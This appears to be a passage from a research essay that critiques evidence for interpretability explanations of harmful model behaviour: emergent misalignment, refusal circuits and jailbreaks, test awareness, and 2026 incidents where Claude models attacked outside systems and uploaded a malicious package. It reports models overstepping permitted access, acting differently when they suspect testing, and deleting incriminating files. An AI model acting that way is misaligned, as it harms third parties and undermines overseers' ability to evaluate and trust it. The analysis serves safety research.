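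The score should separate over-refusals, where the model refuses a harmless request, from missed refusals, where it answers a harmful one. Suppose a test has 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, and the model refuses 30 of the harmless ones and answers 20 of the harmful ones. A simulator that predicts refusals for exactly the harmful prompts is right on 150 prompts, or 75%, but predicts none of the 50 mistakes. Given an explanation about violent verbs, it might also predict refusals for 25 harmless prompts, 18 of them correctly. Its accuracy would rise to only 80.5%, although it would now predict 60% of the over-refusals. It would still predict none of the missed refusals.

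## Explanations of harmful outputs in trained and deployed models

Researchers also use internal concepts to explain harmful outputs. They may claim that a model gave dangerous advice because fine-tuning strengthened an "evil" character, or that it behaved well only because it recognised a test. Developers now make such claims about their own commercial models, whose weights outsiders cannot examine. We can judge these claims with the kinds of test already applied to explanations of refusal: null tests, specificity, necessity, new prompts and prediction.

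### Persona features in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, after which the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result with incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

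Like Minder and colleagues, they compared average activations before and after fine-tuning to find out what had changed inside the model. But they compared individual SAE features, and used 44 prompts likely to elicit misaligned answers. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activation rose most on average across nine misaligned models. They then steered GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

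The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

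The main steering results compare each model with and without steering, so they do not show how often an unrelated feature would have as large an effect. The other 990 candidates are a poor control, because choosing the ten most effective features guarantees that they beat the rest. A fairer control would be to repeat the whole search on 1,000 randomly chosen features and compare the best ten from each search.

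Subtracting the feature is also a weak test of necessity because it may create an off-distribution state, like the negative feature values that Yeo and colleagues used. A raised activation does not always produce misalignment, either. When Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on good health advice, its misalignment fell to 0.5% within 35 training steps, but the feature stayed more active than in the original model.

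The evidence that the features have specific effects is better. On a broader set of prompts, steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. However, no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour, so the toxic persona feature can only be part of the explanation.

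The feature also had some predictive value. Its activation rose when as little as 5% of the training data was incorrect, while misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues see this as an early warning, but it could also be a false alarm, because the models trained on the 5% mixtures scored zero for misalignment. Another experiment favours the early-warning interpretation. A copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests also had raised activation and scored zero for misalignment, but it was more deceptive than a comparison model on other tests.

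They propose that the model learned such characters in pretraining, and that strengthening one makes bad advice easier to predict. In line with this, steering the original model towards the toxic persona reduced its loss on all the incorrect-advice datasets and increased it on almost all the correct-advice ones. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the loss doesn't depend on a grader's judgment of the model's answers.

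*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) refines the comparison so that changes due only to the subject of the training data cancel out. But it selects features by hand, giving priority to features with labels about things such as harmful content, deception or mockery. This makes the explanation more plausible but not more faithful. To conclude that the labels matter, one would also have to steer with the rejected features.

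### Persona vectors and a direction that transfers

A concept direction can affect misalignment in much the same way as a persona feature. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a difference-in-means direction from a model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned. Ablation tests necessity better than subtracting a fixed amount because it removes only as much of the direction as is present.

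One vector worked in many models, which suggests that different kinds of bad training data lead to a similar internal change. This similarity is less surprising if the models share a starting point. For instance, the nine models behind the persona features were all copies of GPT-4o, and a short period of fine-tuning leaves most of a model's representations intact. A stricter test would look for the same concept in models with different pretraining.

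The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related method called persona vectors. Researchers describe a character trait in ordinary language, and an automated procedure turns the description into a difference-in-means direction, the persona vector. Researchers can subtract this vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced, or use it to monitor how strongly a model exhibits the trait.

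Here researchers choose the label before computing the vector, whereas they label a persona feature after finding it. The label can be wrong in either case. For instance, if the examples of malice happen to be theatrical, the vector may partly represent theatricality. A better control than random vectors would then be a vector computed by the same procedure for a character who is theatrical but kind.

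### Tracing a refusal in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced individual responses by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. One prompt asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude refuses because the mixture produces a toxic gas. The example is useful because Claude will write an advertisement for either substance alone, so neither word is enough to cause the refusal.

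They used a method from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, that replaces the model's feed-forward networks with a more interpretable approximation. For Claude, this replacement had 30 million features. On each prompt, "error nodes" that nobody can interpret make up the difference between the two models. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. It produces an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another and the output.

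When a user directly asks for bomb instructions, the graph starts with features for bombs and weapons, which combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for dangerous requests and then for refusals, which promote "I" as the first word of the response. Unlike the circuits for steered refusal, this graph covers the path from the word "bomb" to the response.

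However, the graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test such hypotheses, Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features in Claude, having already settled the groups and their labels. They warn that some of the agreement between the graph and the results can be trivial, because their procedure holds activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer are bound to match the graph. Effects that pass through several features may not exist in Claude. They therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's output.

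In one of these tests, a jailbreak that disguised the subject of a request made Claude begin to answer before it declined. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had represented "bomb" but not the fact that the user wanted to make one. Strongly activating a feature for making a bomb could cause an immediate refusal. Activating features that respond to "bomb" in general raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most, across a range of strengths. This was an unusually good control because these features share the topic, which makes them a harder comparison than random vectors. However, the activation that caused the refusal was ten times the feature's later natural activation, so it may have been off-distribution.

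Another test on the same jailbreak showed that the mechanism that mattered ran through attention, which the graph leaves out. When the researchers set one group of features to zero and kept Claude's attention patterns fixed, Claude refused directly. When they let the attention patterns change, Claude continued to comply despite the same intervention. The researchers also used their findings to predict that a certain change to the prompt would delay the refusal, and it did to some extent.

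The method was less successful at explaining refusals due to lack of knowledge. Activating features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude decline a question about Michael Jordan, and many interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes.

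They also noticed that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. The work on persona features used such a dictionary and looked only at features that became more active, so it could easily have missed a weakened refusal mechanism. But GPT-4o models without safety training became about as misaligned as those with it, so lost refusals are unlikely to be the main cause of emergent misalignment.

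### Good behaviour during tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 examines this possibility. During training, features related to fake or fictional content had become more active on misalignment tests, and the model often said that a scenario looked like a test. The researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent awareness of being tested and steered the model away from them one at a time. Ten were SAE features, and four were differences between pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

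The table shows the results. The honeypots are artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence.

| Test | Said it might be a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent | Over 40% |
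| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

As a null test, Anthropic steered with ten random SAE features of the same length on the honeypots. These reduced stated awareness less than the chosen vectors did and never caused a misaligned action. This makes general damage a less likely explanation, but with only ten random features, the smallest possible p-value for any single vector is $1/11$, or about 0.09. The 9% rate is also the highest among 14 vectors. The four vectors from prompt pairs had different lengths, so the random features were not a matched control for them.

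The system card says that a vector might represent both test awareness and ethical behaviour, but calls this unlikely because the labels do not mention ethics. This reason is weaker for the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content", which promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious". In a scenario about deleting evidence, suppressing this feature could make the model less able to recognise wrongdoing as well as a test. The same explanation fits the vector for fictional and real scenarios less well. The feature and this vector were both among the most effective in longer, simulated conversations, where the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features.

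Anthropic also tested whether the features could predict behaviour without steering. It sampled ten responses to each honeypot prompt from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often. Among responses that did not mention a test, activations of four of the features predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. Activations from the prompt alone were even weaker predictors. The features therefore explain little of why the model misbehaved in some responses and not in others.

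The steering results are also limited because the researchers tuned the steering strength by hand to get large effects without obvious damage. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. This is unusual for the model, and Anthropic says steering may have impaired its reasoning. Even with the most effective vector, at least 91% of the honeypot responses contained no misaligned action, so most of the good behaviour apparently did not depend on that vector.

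*Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes the same experiment as turning "a suspicious 0% misalignment score into a more believable 8%". This goes beyond the evidence. The experiment shows that certain interventions can cause misaligned actions, but it does not estimate how often the unsteered model would misbehave if it took the scenarios to be real.

Results from the later Claude Mythos Preview don't support a simple rule that test awareness improves behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for the model, reports that steering against test awareness and related concepts made the model more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Misaligned behaviour generally increased with awareness across six steering conditions, which are too few to establish a trend, whereas in Sonnet 4.5 lower awareness tended to go with worse behaviour.

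*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the same system card, reports that vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative emotions reduced them, which few people would have guessed from the labels. Because a vector for a positive emotion can make a model more destructive, a rise in misaligned actions is not enough to identify test awareness as the concept involved. Studies of test awareness should therefore compare their vectors with vectors for unrelated concepts, such as emotions, as well as with random features.

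### Attacks on real systems

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In July, the company said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. A commenter on *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* objected that a model's written reasoning can be misleading, and asked whether Anthropic had also examined the activations, edited the reasoning or tried steering.

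In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude wrote. By then it had examined activations and rerun the models on edited transcripts, but it did not report any steering.

The edits test the belief explanation quite directly. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. The researchers added signs that the environment was real shortly before the point where the model committed to this plan. The share of responses in which the model said the environment might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted against outside systems in about 45% of cases. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

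Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model. That is plausible, but the edits may have changed what the model wrote more than what it believed. When researchers asked afterwards whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged that they might in 17% of cases with the added evidence and 10% without it, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. If its belief barely changed, we would not expect its actions to change much.

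The experiments on two other models had better controls. An internal research model had eventually stopped attacking a company it recognised as real. When the model was rerun from that point without edits, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases. Adding a sentence to its reasoning that said the environment was real raised this to 100%. A neutral sentence, which serves as a null test, raised it to 14%, and a sentence saying the environment was simulated lowered it to zero.

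Claude Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. Anthropic therefore expected further evidence that the target was real to make no difference. The model acted against the target in 69% of unedited runs and 67% of runs with an added domain registration record. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a firmer instruction reduced it to zero. The prediction based on the model's explanation was correct, and whether the target was real served as a closely related control for whether the attack was allowed.

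The evidence from activations is weaker. One tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. Where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the tool registered words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched control text, so most of the signal was also present in the control. The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the descriptions suggested that the environment was real.

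Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be invented, and calls the activation results inconclusive on their own. It also used the descriptions to look for signs that the internal research model was rationalising. Such signs appeared in 10 of 210 responses in which the model said it would not attack a real target but continued anyway, and in none of the comparison responses, in which it accepted that the target was real and stopped. If the comparison group was the remaining 15 responses to the same question, it would contain no such signs about half the time even if the true rate were the same, since $(1 - 10/210)^{15} \approx 0.48$.

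### How the cases compare

The table applies the five tests to the four main cases.

| Case | Null test | Specificity | Necessity | New prompts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona (Wang and colleagues) | Main comparison is with no steering | Different features cause different harms | Subtraction suppresses misalignment | Broader harms, but only in copies of GPT-4o | Activation rises before misalignment appears |
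| Refusal circuit (Lindsey and colleagues) | Features on the same topic, in one test | Good in that test | Tested on single prompts, often at high strengths | Works on about a quarter of prompts | One change to a prompt had the expected effect |
| Test awareness (Anthropic) | Ten random features | Effects on ethical judgement not ruled out | Most good behaviour survives steering | Little or no effect on two other tests | Slightly better than chance |
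| Belief in a simulation (Anthropic) | Neutral sentence for one model | Permission separated from reality for another | Edits change beliefs only through text | A few points in three incidents | Confirmed for Opus 4.7 |

The most convincing single result comes from editing transcripts, which doesn't require interpreting activations. But it tests a claim about what the model read and wrote, and provides little evidence about which internal component represented the belief.

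### What outsiders can check

Without the weights, outsiders cannot choose their own null vectors or repeat the steering. They can still test the parts of an explanation that concern prompts if the model is publicly available. Anyone with access to Claude 3.5 Haiku could ask it for advertisements for bleach and ammonia, and for other pairs of cleaning products, some dangerous when mixed and some not. If it refused safe pairs as often as dangerous ones, the claim that it infers the danger would be doubtful, whatever the attribution graph showed.

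Researchers can also repeat a method on open models. Wang and colleagues released their test prompts, graders and code for generating datasets. They also cite work by Turner and colleagues that produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 500 million parameters. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time. Researchers could run the missing null tests on such models, although the results might not hold for GPT-4o.

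For the 2026 incidents, Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check how Anthropic classified the model's statements. It also gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, an initial eight weeks to investigate, with access to further transcripts and employees. Anthropic's description of the agreement does not mention activations, so it is unclear whether METR can repeat the internal measurements.

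Developers could make their claims easier to check without releasing weights. They could publish the result for every vector they tried, including the random ones, and say which vectors, strengths and prompts they had chosen before seeing the results. An outside evaluator could also send the developer unseen prompts and ask it to predict the model's responses from the activations before the model responds.
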